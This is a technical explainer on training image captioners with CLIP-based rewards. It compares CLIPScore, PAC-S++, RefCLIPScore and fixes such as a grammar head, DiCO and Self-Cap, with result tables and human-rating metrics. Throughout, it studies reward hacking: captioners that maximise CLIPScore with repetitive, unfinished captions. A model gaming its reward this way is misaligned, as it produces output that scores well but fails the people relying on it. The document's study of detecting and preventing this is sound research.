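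Details that appear in a caption but not in the references are not always correct. For a picture of a dog with a plate of food, two references mention broccoli, while the model trained on CLIPScore wrote about macaroni and pasta. CIDEr treats an invented food the same as one that the reference writers overlooked.

One way to estimate the effect of broken language is to repair it while keeping CLIPScore in the reward. Cho and colleagues did this with a "grammar head", a small network that takes CLIP's embedding of a caption and estimates the probability, $g(c)$, that the caption is grammatical.

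The head learns from reference captions and corrupted copies of them, so nobody has to label captions for grammar. To make a corrupted copy, the program picks one of five edits at random:

- repeat a run of up to three words, one to three times
- delete a run of up to three words
- insert up to three random words
- replace up to three words with random ones
- shuffle the whole caption

Training then minimises the binary cross-entropy,

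$$L = -y\log g(c) - (1-y)\log\big(1-g(c)\big)$$

where $y$ is 1 for a reference and 0 for a corrupted copy. CLIP's text encoder trains together with the head, on this loss plus CLIP's original matching loss, while the image encoder stays fixed.

The captioner's new reward adds $g(c)$ to CLIPScore. The formula is $2\,\text{CLIPScore} + g(c)$ in the preprint but $\text{CLIPScore} + 2g(c)$ in the published version. Under either formula, broken language no longer increases the reward if the head detects it. The broken captions had gained about 0.10 in CLIPScore, which adds at most 0.2 to the new reward, while a drop in $g(c)$ from 1 to 0 subtracts 1 or 2.

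Adding the grammar score raised CIDEr from 11.2 to 71.0, which recovers 60% of what it had lost since cross-entropy training. BLEU-4 recovered 41% of its loss. Broken language therefore explains very roughly half of the drop in both scores. The rest is consistent with captions that include details the references lack or that use different wording.

This estimate could be wrong in either direction. The head's only examples of good grammar are COCO captions, so it may also reward COCO's usual phrasing, which would raise CIDEr without making the captions more fluent. On the other hand, the repaired captions still have some faults, such as "a person walking on a bike" and a single zebra "standing together".

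After the repair, a third of the CLIPScore gain remained, compared with two thirds of the retrieval gain. The meaningless endings may explain the difference. An ending shared by many captions can raise CLIPScore by bringing them all closer to images in general, but it can't help CLIP tell one image from another, so removing it does little harm to retrieval. The grammar score also changed the training objective, so some of the lost CLIPScore may have come from real details.

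### How well the repair works

The repaired model repeats about 1.5 words per caption, the same as the cross-entropy captioner in the count by Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues. The grammar head learned to detect repetition, among other faults, but its training data contains far fewer examples of unfinished endings. For a ten-word caption, the printed code deletes the last words in only about 2% of corrupted copies, and some of those would still read as complete sentences.

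Artificial errors may also differ from the ones a captioner makes. Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues trained a CLIP-based reward with two different sets of bad captions, one made up of hand-made corruptions and one of output from captioners that had already exploited CLIPScore and a similar metric. A captioner trained on the resulting reward reached a CIDEr of 41.2 with the hand-made set and 81.4 with the captioner output. CIDEr is an imperfect measure of fluency, but the gap suggests that a reward works better when it is trained on a model's actual mistakes.

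RefCLIPScore barely changes when the captions' broken language is repaired. Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization*, rescored both models and got 0.786 for the broken captions and 0.792 for the repaired ones. On CIDEr, which compares the words themselves, the same two models scored 11.2 and 71.0. Comparing captions with human references through CLIP's embeddings is therefore not enough to detect broken language.

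### Testing for detail

COCO's short references are a poor test of detailed captions, so Cho and colleagues built FineCapEval, a dataset of 1,000 images, half from COCO and half from a collection of web images. For each image, five people listed phrases for the background, the objects and the relations between them, and wrote one detailed caption.

The first three columns below give word recall, the average percentage of words in each human phrase that appear in the model's caption. The last column gives the CIDEr score, computed against the detailed captions.

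| Training | Background | Objects | Relations | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 11.6 | 13.0 | 19.8 | 13.5 |
| CIDEr reward | 13.1 | 23.1 | 22.4 | 12.8 |
| CLIPScore reward | 20.8 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 13.9 |
| CIDEr and CLIPScore | 13.0 | 23.4 | 21.7 | 13.0 |
| CLIPScore and a grammar score | 21.8 | 25.5 | 27.5 | 19.3 |

With these references, the broken captions scored slightly higher on CIDEr than the captions from the model trained on CIDEr, 13.9 to 12.8. With COCO's references, the scores were 11.2 and 124.9. The broken captions were no better than before, but the new references were longer and more detailed, which put the CIDEr-trained model's short captions at a disadvantage.

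Word recall rewards coverage and ignores grammar. It counts words in any order and does not penalise extra ones, so a long list of nouns could score well. The printed code also matches words inside longer ones, so "car" would match "carpet". The repaired model's results are more convincing because it covered about as much as the broken model without the repetition.

The captioning method *CCCaption* (2026) uses separate rewards for completeness and correctness. Completeness is the share of facts in the image that the caption covers, and correctness is the share of the caption's facts that the image supports. The correctness reward would penalise invented details, unlike word recall. Neither reward measures grammar.

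### Which captions people preferred

Cho and colleagues also asked Mechanical Turk workers to compare the repaired model's captions with those of the CIDEr and cross-entropy models. Ten workers judged captions of 50 web images on each of five criteria. The table gives the percentage of choices for each model, and ties make up the rest.

| Criterion | Repaired model | CIDEr model | Repaired model | Cross-entropy model |
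|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 51.0 | 30.8 | 49.0 | 41.8 |
| Background | 53.9 | 25.4 | 52.8 | 35.0 |
| Object | 55.2 | 32.8 | 52.0 | 36.6 |
| Attribute | 55.8 | 37.2 | 57.2 | 36.8 |
| Relation | 49.2 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 44.2 |

People clearly preferred the repaired model to the one trained on CIDEr, even though its CIDEr score on COCO was 54 points lower. Its overall lead over the cross-entropy model, 49.0 to 41.8, is much weaker and could be due to chance, since there were only about 500 judgements. The two models scored almost the same on relations.

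The workers weren't asked separately about fluency, so they may have accepted some clumsy language in exchange for more detail. They also didn't see captions from the unrepaired model, so this test can't show how much the broken language mattered to readers.

In a later experiment that included both versions, Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues showed people pairs of captions for COCO images, one from their own captioner and one from a competitor. They asked which caption would be more helpful to someone who could not see the image, and which was more correct in grammar and content. A tie counted as half a choice for each caption.

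When comparing captions with those of a third model, people preferred the unrepaired model's only 11.2% of the time for helpfulness and 17.9% for correctness, compared with 41.3% and 36.7% for the repaired model's. The unrepaired captions were much less useful to people despite their higher CLIPScore and retrieval rate. This evidence is indirect because people didn't compare the two versions with each other. The correctness question also combined grammar with accuracy, so its results don't separate the two.

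### Mixing CLIPScore with CIDEr

In *L-CLIPScore*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2025) found a similar collapse with a smaller version of CLIP. They compressed CLIP from 151 million parameters to 52 million, which nearly halved the time to score a batch of captions. Their metric, L-CLIPScore, applies the CLIPScore formula to the smaller model's embeddings.

They first trained a captioner on COCO with cross-entropy, then used L-CLIPScore and CIDEr as rewards in different proportions. The reward was

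$$R = \alpha \cdot \text{L-CLIPScore} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{CIDEr}$$

The formula printed in the paper applies $\alpha$ to CIDEr instead, but the paper's description and results fit the version given here. All scores in the table are multiplied by 100.

| Weight on L-CLIPScore ($\alpha$) | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | SPICE | L-CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 114.5 | 33.9 | 19.9 | 76.3 |
| 0.3 | 116.2 | 34.2 | 20.6 | 77.3 |
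| 0.5 | 115.3 | 34.4 | 20.4 | 77.4 |
| 0.7 | 116.7 | 34.6 | 20.7 | 78.0 |
| 1 | 47.2 | 18.3 | 18.2 | 82.3 |

When L-CLIPScore was the only reward, the captions repeated words for visible things and lost their sentence structure. One described "a doughnut with a doughnut cup on a plate". Their CIDEr score was 59% lower than with the CIDEr reward, but their SPICE score was only 9% lower. Since SPICE largely ignores grammar, the captions probably still contained most of the facts in the reference captions.

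Li, Peng and colleagues explain this as reward hacking. Their metric measures how well a caption matches the image but does not explicitly constrain syntax. Repeating words that correlate strongly with the image raises the score, while articles, prepositions and sentence structure add little. This is consistent with tests on scrambled captions, in which CLIP made weak use of word order.

Of the three mixtures, the one that weighted L-CLIPScore at 0.7 and CIDEr at 0.3 scored highest. Its CIDEr score was even higher than that of the model trained on CIDEr alone. But the three mixtures differ by only 1.4 CIDEr points, and counting the end-of-sequence token can lower CIDEr by roughly 2. The evidence for the 7:3 ratio is therefore weak, and Li, Peng and colleagues describe the differences between mixtures as small.

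CIDEr also has more influence than its weight suggests, because it varies much more than L-CLIPScore. From the CIDEr model to the collapsed one, CIDEr falls by 0.673 on its unmultiplied scale and L-CLIPScore rises by 0.060. If the program adds the scores on these scales, then at the 7:3 ratio the fall in CIDEr lowers the reward by 0.3 × 0.673 = 0.20, and the rise in L-CLIPScore adds 0.7 × 0.060 = 0.04. By this estimate, the broken captions would get a higher reward only if L-CLIPScore had more than about 92% of the weight. The experiment tested no L-CLIPScore weight between 70% and 100%, so it doesn't show where the collapse begins.

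The model that Cho and colleagues trained on a mixed reward scored 124.6 on CIDEr and 0.772 on CLIPScore. These scores are also close to those of the model trained on CIDEr alone, so CIDEr probably dominated this mixed reward too.

### Does CIDEr supply grammar or conformity?

Li, Peng and colleagues argue that CIDEr forces the model to follow the sentence structure of the references. CIDEr does penalise most repetition and scrambled phrases, but it doesn't guarantee complete sentences: Guo and colleagues found captions with bad endings.

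CIDEr also rewards a caption for using the same words as the references, whether or not grammar requires them. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, captions from the model trained with CLIPScore and CIDEr covered 13.0% of the background, about the same as with CIDEr alone (13.1%), while captions from the model trained with CLIPScore and the grammar score covered 21.8%. The right image ranked first for only 24.4% of captions when CIDEr was added, compared with 35.8% when the grammar score was added. Adding CIDEr prevented the collapse but also removed most of the extra detail that CLIPScore was meant to encourage.

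A captioner can stay fluent on a CLIPScore reward without CIDEr. *Direct CLIP-Based Optimization* (DiCO), the method of Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues, is based on the objective

$$\max_f\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(c,I)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f \,\|\, f_*\big)$$

where $r(c,I)$ is the reward for caption $c$ of image $I$, $f$ is the captioner in training and $f_*$ is the cross-entropy model it started from. The second term measures how far their word probabilities have moved apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Nonsense endings are costly because the cross-entropy model gives them a very low probability. In practice, the captioner writes five captions per image, CLIPScore picks the best, and training makes that caption more probable relative to the other four, without using reinforcement learning.

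The table compares DiCO with ordinary SCST. Both start from the same model and use CLIPScore as the reward. The grammar column gives the percentage of captions that a classifier based on Cho and colleagues' text encoder labelled grammatical.

| Training | CIDEr | CLIPScore | Right image ranked first | Judged grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 126.6 | 0.758 | 27.7% | – |
| SCST | 1.1 | 0.865 | 43.3% | 2.6% |
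| DiCO | 82.6 | 0.837 | 46.5% | 95.4% |

DiCO kept about three quarters of the CLIPScore gain and had a higher retrieval rate than SCST. The classifier learned from artificial errors, so its 95.4% may overstate how many captions were fully correct, but it is still far above 2.6%. DiCO's CIDEr score was still 44 points below the cross-entropy model's, about a third of the drop under SCST. That fraction is close to the 40% that remained after the grammar repair, which supports the estimate that much of the loss in CIDEr comes from something other than broken language.

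DiCO still depends on human references indirectly, because the cross-entropy model learned its language from COCO captions, but it doesn't compare each new caption with the references for that image. *Multimodal Knowledge Alignment with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes another approach, which adds two terms to a CLIP reward. One is the caption's likelihood as text, judged without the image, and the other is a penalty for repetition. These terms encourage fluent language without requiring the caption to mention the same things as a human writer.

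## One captioner trained on five rewards

Rewards are hard to compare across separate experiments because the captioner and its training usually differ too. In *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training*, Sarto, Moratelli and colleagues (2024) changed only the reward. They trained a small Transformer captioner on COCO with cross-entropy, then continued training that model separately with each of five rewards: CIDEr, CLIPScore, RefCLIPScore, and their own metrics PAC-S++ and RefPAC-S++.

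The second stage used a form of SCST and lasted one pass through the training images. For each image, the model generated five captions by beam search. The baseline was the average reward of the five captions instead of the score of a greedy caption.

Alongside the usual metrics, the researchers used two simple measures of language errors. Rep-n is the average number of repeated n-grams per caption. %Incorrect is the percentage of captions that end in a preposition, conjunction or determiner, as in "on a".

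Some repetition of single words is normal. "A man riding a wave on a surfboard" has two repeats if every "a" after the first counts, so a Rep-1 of about 1.5 does not indicate a problem. Good captions almost never repeat a run of four words, which makes Rep-4 easier to interpret.

### How PAC-S++ differs from CLIPScore

PAC-S++ uses the same formula and network architecture as CLIPScore, but its embeddings come from a version of CLIP trained further on COCO. Sarto, Barraco and colleagues (2023) introduced this method with an earlier metric, PAC-S, in *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Image and Video Captioning Evaluation*.

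COCO's captions are cleaner than web text, but there are far fewer of them. The researchers therefore add machine-made examples. For every image $v$ and its human caption $t$, the image generator Stable Diffusion makes a second image $v'$ from the caption, and the captioning model BLIP writes a second caption $t'$ for the image. Training minimises

$$L = L(v,t) + 0.1\,L(v',t) + 0.001\,L(v,t')$$

where each term is CLIP's usual matching loss for that kind of pair. PAC-S trained only the last layer of each encoder. PAC-S++ instead adds small trainable matrices to every layer and leaves CLIP's original weights unchanged, a technique called low-rank adaptation.

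On FOIL, where one caption has a wrong noun, PAC-S++ scored the true caption higher 90.2% of the time, compared with 87.2% for CLIPScore. The generated data helped only a little. Across seven benchmarks, PAC-S++ beat PAC-S by an average of 0.20 points when it used only COCO's own pairs and by 0.78 points when it also used both kinds of generated data.

The further training matters much more for some other encoders. With SigLIP, a newer model similar to CLIP, the plain CLIPScore formula got 52.5% on FOIL, close to chance, and PAC-S++ training raised this to 94.1%. Replacing CLIP with a newer encoder therefore doesn't necessarily give a better metric.

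The training batches contain only complete sentences and no broken captions, so the loss does not directly train the encoder to place an unfinished or repetitive caption further from the image.

### The results

The table shows the results for a captioner that receives its image features from ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP's image encoder.

| Reward | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | SPICE | CLIPScore | PAC-S++ | RefCLIPScore | Rep-1 | Rep-4 | %Incorrect |
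|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy) | 33.1 | 112.4 | 20.5 | 0.755 | 0.712 | 0.804 | 1.47 | 0.005 | 0.3 |
| CIDEr | 40.4 | 129.6 | 21.6 | 0.751 | 0.714 | 0.806 | 1.32 | 0.004 | 24.7 |
| CLIPScore | 12.1 | 1.1 | 20.0 | 0.844 | 0.744 | 0.767 | 12.23 | 0.795 | 99.2 |
| PAC-S++ | 19.4 | 36.3 | 22.4 | 0.813 | 0.755 | 0.801 | 5.13 | 0.229 | 0.7 |
| RefCLIPScore | 26.3 | 92.5 | 21.4 | 0.799 | 0.735 | 0.829 | 2.57 | 0.103 | 0.3 |
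| RefPAC-S++ | 30.5 | 109.1 | 22.2 | 0.784 | 0.740 | 0.822 | 1.79 | 0.026 | 0.3 |

### CIDEr: every score but one looks healthy

Training with CIDEr as the reward raised BLEU-4 by 7.3 points and CIDEr by 17.2. SPICE also rose, and the three embedding scores changed by no more than 0.004. Repetition fell slightly, but about a quarter of the captions ended on a function word, up from 0.3%.

Three of the six captions the paper prints for this reward end mid-phrase, including "A street sign on the side of a". Experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that this reward left out the end-of-sequence token. If so, some of the 17.2 points came from the incomplete endings, though the paper does not rescore the captions without them.

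Of the measures in the table, only %Incorrect shows this failure. CIDEr goes up and CLIPScore stays level, so a reader who saw only those two scores would miss it. Rep-1 drops slightly, which makes the model look better still. Sarto and colleagues note that the CIDEr reward generally leads to shorter captions, and this may explain the drop, since a shorter caption has fewer chances to repeat "a".

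The 2025 revision of the paper also reports scores from Polos, a metric trained on human ratings of captions. The cross-entropy captions and the CIDEr captions both averaged 0.651, so training a metric on human ratings evidently does not guarantee that it will score unfinished sentences lower.

### CLIPScore: large differences in how far the scores fell

Training with the CLIPScore reward raised CLIPScore by 0.089 but made the captions much less fluent. They repeated 12 words on average, and 99.2% ended on a function word. CIDEr fell by 99%, BLEU-4 by 63% and METEOR by 17%, but SPICE and Polos fell by only 2% each, with Polos dropping from 0.651 to 0.635.

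SPICE changed little because the captions still named most of the same things and the metric barely penalises repetition. Someone who saw only the CLIPScore and SPICE results might therefore conclude that image match had improved a lot with almost no loss in quality.

CIDEr exposes the failure, but the size of the score drop is misleading. Suppose a caption contains 12 repeated words and 13 different ones. Against a ten-word reference, CIDEr-D's length penalty multiplies the score of this 25-word caption by 0.04, which alone would reduce a score of 112 to about 5, even if all the language were good. A CIDEr of 1.1 is therefore a sign that the captions have changed drastically, but Rep-n is needed to show how.

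PAC-S++ failed as an independent check on these captions because it is too similar to CLIPScore. Their PAC-S++ score was 0.744, higher than the 0.712 for the earlier, fluent captions.

RefCLIPScore did fall, but only from 0.804 to 0.767. Because it is a harmonic mean, we can work back to the part that compares the caption with the closest reference. If $H$ is RefCLIPScore and $a$ is CLIPScore, that similarity is

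$$b = \frac{aH}{2a-H}$$

This calculation gives about 0.86 for the cross-entropy captions and 0.70 for the broken ones. The figures are approximate because they are based on the averages in the table. The comparison with human captions lowered the score of the broken captions, but their higher CLIPScore offset much of the drop. Researchers who use RefCLIPScore would learn more by reporting its two parts separately.

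### PAC-S++ and the rewards that use references

PAC-S++ was a safer reward than CLIPScore. The captioner trained on PAC-S++ achieved about two thirds of the CLIPScore gain of the one trained on CLIPScore, but it repeated fewer than half as many words and its captions almost never ended on a function word. It also had the highest SPICE score in the table. However, it still repeated three and a half times as many words as before the second stage, and its CIDEr score fell to 36.3.

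Sarto and colleagues credit the improvement to the cleaner data behind their embeddings. Better sensitivity to word order probably doesn't explain it, at least for the earlier metric, PAC-S, which did worse than CLIPScore in Ahmadi and Agrawal's test on scrambled sentences. By that test alone, PAC-S should have been the worse reward, but when Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues trained a captioner on each metric, the PAC-S captions repeated 5.1 words on average, compared with 11.2 for the CLIPScore captions.

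PAC-S++ agrees more closely with human ratings than the older PAC-S, but it was no better as a reward. Training with PAC-S led to a CIDEr of 40.7 and training with PAC-S++ to 36.3, with nearly equal repetition. Both runs appear to have started from the same model, since the two papers report identical scores for it.

Adding references to the reward made a larger difference. With RefCLIPScore as the reward, CIDEr stayed at 92.5 and Rep-1 at 2.6, while the captioner kept half the gain in CLIPScore. By the formula above, its captions' similarity to the closest reference stayed at about 0.86. Broken captions lose more reward through lower similarity to the closest reference than they gain through better image match.

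The captioner trained on RefPAC-S++ stayed closest to the starting model, with a CIDEr of 109.1 and a third of the CLIPScore gain. Its Rep-4 still rose from 0.005 to 0.026, so repeated phrases became more common but remained rare.

The ranking was similar on images unlike COCO's. Sarto and colleagues tested the same captioners on nocaps, whose images include objects missing from COCO, and on VizWiz, which contains photographs taken by people with visual impairments. The RefPAC-S++ captioner's CIDEr scores were 73.1 on nocaps and 29.4 on VizWiz, above the cross-entropy model's 67.6 and 27.8. The CLIPScore captioner scored 1.6 and 1.1. The paper gives no error counts for these datasets. All the captioners were trained on COCO's short sentences, so the results may not apply to systems that write whole paragraphs.

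### Why both error counts are necessary

The researchers repeated the experiment with image features from ViT-L/14, a larger encoder. Training on CIDEr raised the CIDEr score from 119.4 to 143.3, and 32.3% of captions had bad endings. Training on CLIPScore again led to collapse, with a CIDEr score of 1.4, but only 34.8% of the captions ended on a function word, compared with 99.2% in the original experiment.

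| Reward, with ViT-L/14 | CIDEr | CLIPScore | Rep-1 | Rep-4 | %Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy) | 119.4 | 0.749 | 1.47 | 0.002 | 0.3 |
| CIDEr | 143.3 | 0.750 | 1.43 | 0.002 | 32.3 |
| CLIPScore | 1.4 | 0.840 | 11.23 | 1.012 | 34.8 |
| PAC-S++ | 51.8 | 0.812 | 4.16 | 0.129 | 1.3 |
| RefCLIPScore | 101.9 | 0.800 | 2.16 | 0.046 | 0.7 |
| RefPAC-S++ | 118.9 | 0.782 | 1.47 | 0.011 | 0.9 |

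The CIDEr and CLIPScore captioners have about equally bad %Incorrect scores, but Rep-1 shows that the CLIPScore captioner repeats nearly eight times as many words. Of the two metrics, only %Incorrect distinguishes the CIDEr captioner from the cross-entropy one.

The fall from 99.2% to 34.8% probably does not mean the captions improved, because repetition hardly changed. A collapsed captioner tends to use stock endings, and whether their last word is a noun or a preposition may be largely chance. All six examples printed for the CLIPScore reward end on a noun, as in "calm water area area" and "in the background of setting setting", so they all pass %Incorrect.

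%Incorrect would also miss a caption that stops at an adjective, such as "a man in a black", and would wrongly flag "a kitchen with the lights on". Rep-n doesn't detect missing words or agreement errors. Comparisons using Rep-n can also depend on which n a paper reports. With ViT-L/14, the RefPAC-S++ captioner had the same Rep-1 as the cross-entropy model, but its Rep-4 was five times as high.

A broader test confirms that both counts miss many errors. In Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues' work on DiCO, a grammar classifier accepted only 3.9% of captions after CLIPScore training with ViT-B/32, about as few as with ViT-L/14. After PAC-S training, it accepted about 73% with either encoder. In the comparison above, the closely related PAC-S++ reward produced bad endings in at most 1.3% of captions, so a captioner can have a near-zero %Incorrect and still make many other errors. The classifier's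 percentages are only rough, however.

Neither comparison includes human ratings of fluency. The closest evidence is the DiCO user study, where people preferred captions from SCST with the PAC-S reward to DiCO's captions 44.6% of the time for helpfulness and 40.6% for correctness. The SCST captions repeated about twice as many words as DiCO's, so readers apparently tolerated the repetition or valued something else in them.

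One research group at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia designed PAC-S++, chose the error counts and ran all these experiments. The collapse under CLIPScore is well supported because Cho and colleagues had found it independently. The evidence for PAC-S++'s advantage as a reward comes from this group's results, which the paper reports as single figures without repeated runs.

### A reward model that learns from the captioner's mistakes

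Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues also tried to repair the reward directly with Self-Cap, a method that trains CLIP to reject the captions a flawed reward produces. They first trained two captioners, one on CLIPScore and one on PAC-S, and collected a caption from each for every training image. The method description specifies the reference-based versions of these rewards, but the results section names only CLIPScore and PAC-S, so it is unclear how flawed the collected captions were.

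They then trained CLIP further on batches of N images, their N human captions and the 2N collected captions. For image $i$, the loss is

$$L_i = -\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{2} e^{z_{ij}^{k}/\tau}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of image $i$ to human caption $j$, and $z_{ij}^{k}$ is its similarity to the caption that captioner $k$ wrote for image $j$. The second sum is the only change from CLIP's ordinary loss for images.

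In ordinary batches, CLIP can find the right text from its nouns alone. Here, two of the wrong texts describe the same picture and probably name the same things. To score the human caption above them, CLIP has to use other differences, including repetition and odd endings. The finished model then provides the reward in SCST.

The table compares rewards for a captioner with ViT-B/32 features. Two of the retrieval rates, for CLIPScore and PAC-S, come from the DiCO paper.

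| Reward | CIDEr | CLIPScore | Rep-1 | Rep-4 | Right image ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy) | 112.4 | 0.755 | 1.47 | 0.009 or less | 24.8% |
| CIDEr | 129.0 | 0.757 | 1.36 | 0.001 | 25.7% |
| CLIPScore | 1.1 | 0.851 | 11.17 | 0.395 | 43.4% |
| PAC-S | 40.7 | 0.810 | 5.08 | 0.260 | 50.0% |
| Self-Cap | 81.4 | 0.800 | 2.63 | 0.063 | 47.1% |

Compared with the PAC-S reward, Self-Cap doubled the captioner's CIDEr score and halved its repetition, with only a small loss in retrieval. The captions still contained errors, such as the missing article in "A group of men and women sitting around a dinner table at restaurant", which would affect neither Rep-n nor %Incorrect.

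Self-Cap and the grammar score that Cho and colleagues added to CLIPScore performed about equally well. With the same type of image encoder, both gave a CIDEr of about 72 and a CLIPScore of 0.78. Self-Cap's captions identified their images slightly more often (37.7% versus 35.3%) but repeated more words (an average of 2.7 versus 1.5).

### Why hand-made errors worked worse

Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues also tested bad captions made with hand-written rules. They wanted to imitate three faults of captioners trained on CLIP rewards: stopping too early, repeating the last word and mentioning the same thing twice. Their program repeated or removed random words in COCO captions, swapped two words, or replaced a word with a random one from the dataset's vocabulary.

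| Bad captions used to train the reward model | CIDEr of the resulting captioner |
|---|---|
| Hand-made errors | 41.2 |
| Output of the CLIPScore captioner | 57.3 |
| Output of the PAC-S captioner | 78.9 |
| Output of both captioners | 81.4 |
| Hand-made errors and PAC-S output | 70.0 |
| Hand-made errors and output of both | 60.4 |

The hand-made errors gave almost the same CIDEr as the plain PAC-S reward, which reached 40.7. Adding them to the output of both captioners lowered the score by 21 points. The paper does not explain the drop.

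One likely reason is that random edits rarely resemble the faults that earn a high reward. Deleting a random word seldom cuts off the end of a caption, and a random replacement usually makes the caption fit the image worse, so CLIP can score it low without using grammar. A captioner trained on a CLIP reward adds plausible filler such as "in the background of a home area setting". The reward model may need examples of such filler in training to learn to score it low.

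Hand-made errors can still be useful, since Cho and colleagues trained their grammar score on similar ones. That score was a separate term in the reward, which may be easier to learn than a single similarity that fits both kinds of judgement. The comparison of training sets uses CIDEr and other standard metrics but not Rep-n, so part of the 40-point gap may reflect caption length or COCO-like wording.

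Self-Cap collects its bad captions once, before the final training begins, so the reward model has no examples of any new way the captioner then learns to raise the reward. The remaining repetition suggests that this happened to some extent. Another round of collecting bad captions and retraining would test this.

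## Human ratings of fluency and the measures built to match them

Rep-n and %Incorrect count only a few kinds of error. To find out whether a metric reflects what readers notice, researchers compare its ranking of a set of captions with the ranking from human ratings of the same captions.

The usual measure of similarity is Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on every pair of captions in the set. A pair is concordant if the metric and the raters prefer the same caption, and discordant if they prefer different ones. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs among $n$ captions,

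$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Suppose raters give four captions 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a metric gives them 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7. Five of the six pairs are concordant and one is discordant, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

Ratings on a short scale produce many ties, and two variants of tau deal with them differently:

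$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_h)(C+D+T_m)}}, \qquad \tau_c = \frac{2m\,(C-D)}{n^2\,(m-1)}$$

Here $T_h$ is the number of pairs tied only in the human ratings, $T_m$ is the number tied only in the metric's scores, and $m$ is the number of distinct values in whichever list has fewer. Ties shrink the denominator of tau-b but not of tau-c, so tau-c tends to be lower when raters give most captions the same score. Papers usually multiply both by 100, and the figures below are scaled the same way.

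### What raters judged in the standard benchmarks

Hodosh, Young and Hockenmaier (2013) collected the ratings known as Flickr8k-Expert to test systems that choose a caption for an image from a pool of 1,000 existing ones. Three judges scored each choice from 1, for a caption unrelated to the image, to 4, for one that describes it without errors. People had written every caption in the pool, so Hodosh and colleagues saw no need to rate the captions' language.

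Flickr8k-CF is a larger set of 145,000 yes-or-no votes by crowd workers on whether a caption matched an image. A caption's rating is its share of yes votes. The third common benchmark, Composite, has about 12,000 ratings and includes captions written by machines. Composite's raters scored captions from 1 to 5 on either correctness or detail, according to *SMURF* (Feinglass and Yang, 2021).

Hessel and colleagues used all three benchmarks to validate CLIPScore.

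| Metric | Flickr8k-Expert (tau-c) | Flickr8k-CF (tau-b) | Composite (tau-c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 30.8 | 16.9 | 30.6 |
| ROUGE-L | 32.3 | 19.9 | 32.4 |
| METEOR | 41.8 | 22.2 | 38.9 |
| CIDEr | 43.9 | 24.6 | 37.7 |
| SPICE | 44.9 | 24.4 | 40.3 |
| CLIPScore | 51.2 | 34.4 | 53.8 |
| RefCLIPScore | 53.0 | 36.4 | 55.4 |

CLIPScore matched the human ratings more closely than any of the older metrics, without using references. But these ratings measure how well a caption matches its image. A metric can ignore grammar in Flickr8k-Expert and still match the ratings just as closely, because nearly all the captions are fluent and the judges did not score fluency.

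The results for BLEU support this reading. Its longer n-grams are supposed to reflect fluency, yet BLEU-1, which matches only single words, did slightly better than BLEU-4 on both Flickr8k-Expert (32.3) and Composite (31.3). SPICE, which largely ignores grammar, did better than both.

Hessel and colleagues also used Flickr8k-Expert and Composite to decide which metrics researchers should report. They added metrics to a set one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variation in the ratings. CLIPScore came first on both benchmarks, and SPICE was among the top three on Flickr8k-Expert. Based on this result, they recommend reporting CLIPScore with a strong reference-based metric, such as SPICE.

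CLIPScore and SPICE together would not have detected the collapse of the captioner trained on CLIPScore. The advice to use them together came from ratings that barely depended on fluency, so it could not include a check on fluency.

### How often captioners made fluency errors

*Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2021) introduced THumB, a protocol that scores fluency separately. Four of the researchers rated one human caption and four machine captions for each of 500 COCO test images. They did not know which system had written which caption, and at least one native English speaker checked the fluency of each caption.

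Each caption gets a score from 1 to 5 for precision (how accurate its information is) and another for recall (how much of the important content it covers). The overall score is the average of the two, minus any penalties. The fluency penalty is 0.1 for a slip that software could easily correct, such as "a otter", 0.5 for a duplication such as "donuts and doughnuts", and 0.5 or more for a broken sentence.

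Kasai and colleagues first tried rating fluency from 1 to 5 as well, but found that most captions were highly fluent. The smallest penalty is 0.1, so the share of captions with any fluency error can be no higher than the average penalty divided by 0.1.

| Captions by | Precision | Recall | Average fluency penalty | Captions penalised, at most | CIDEr | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.82 | 4.35 | 0.019 | 19% | 111.5 | 0.791 |
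| VinVL-large | 4.54 | 3.97 | 0.005 | 5% | 141.8 | 0.784 |
| VinVL-base | 4.47 | 3.95 | 0.001 | 1% | 138.4 | 0.779 |
| Unified-VLP | 4.35 | 3.77 | 0.004 | 4% | 128.5 | 0.771 |
| Up-Down | 4.29 | 3.50 | 0.014 | 14% | 110.7 | 0.746 |

The human captions had the largest fluency penalty, even though Kasai and colleagues had replaced the worst 13% of them. They were still the best captions overall because they were more accurate and covered more of the image. CIDEr scored them below three of the four captioning models, by up to 30 points.

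Unified-VLP and both versions of VinVL were trained on CIDEr, yet they made fewer fluency errors than Up-Down, which was trained only with cross-entropy. If a quarter of a captioner's captions stopped mid-phrase and raters treated them as broken sentences, its average penalty would be at least 0.125. All four captioners had average penalties well below that, so their training presumably avoided cutting captions short, perhaps by counting the end-of-sequence token.

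Kasai and colleagues conclude that fluency is no longer crucial for ranking these models. Their conclusion does not extend to captioners trained on CLIPScore, or on CIDEr without the end token, which make far more errors.

They also used Pearson's correlation to measure how well the metrics track each kind of score. The correlation is 1 when two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

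| Metric | Precision | Recall | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
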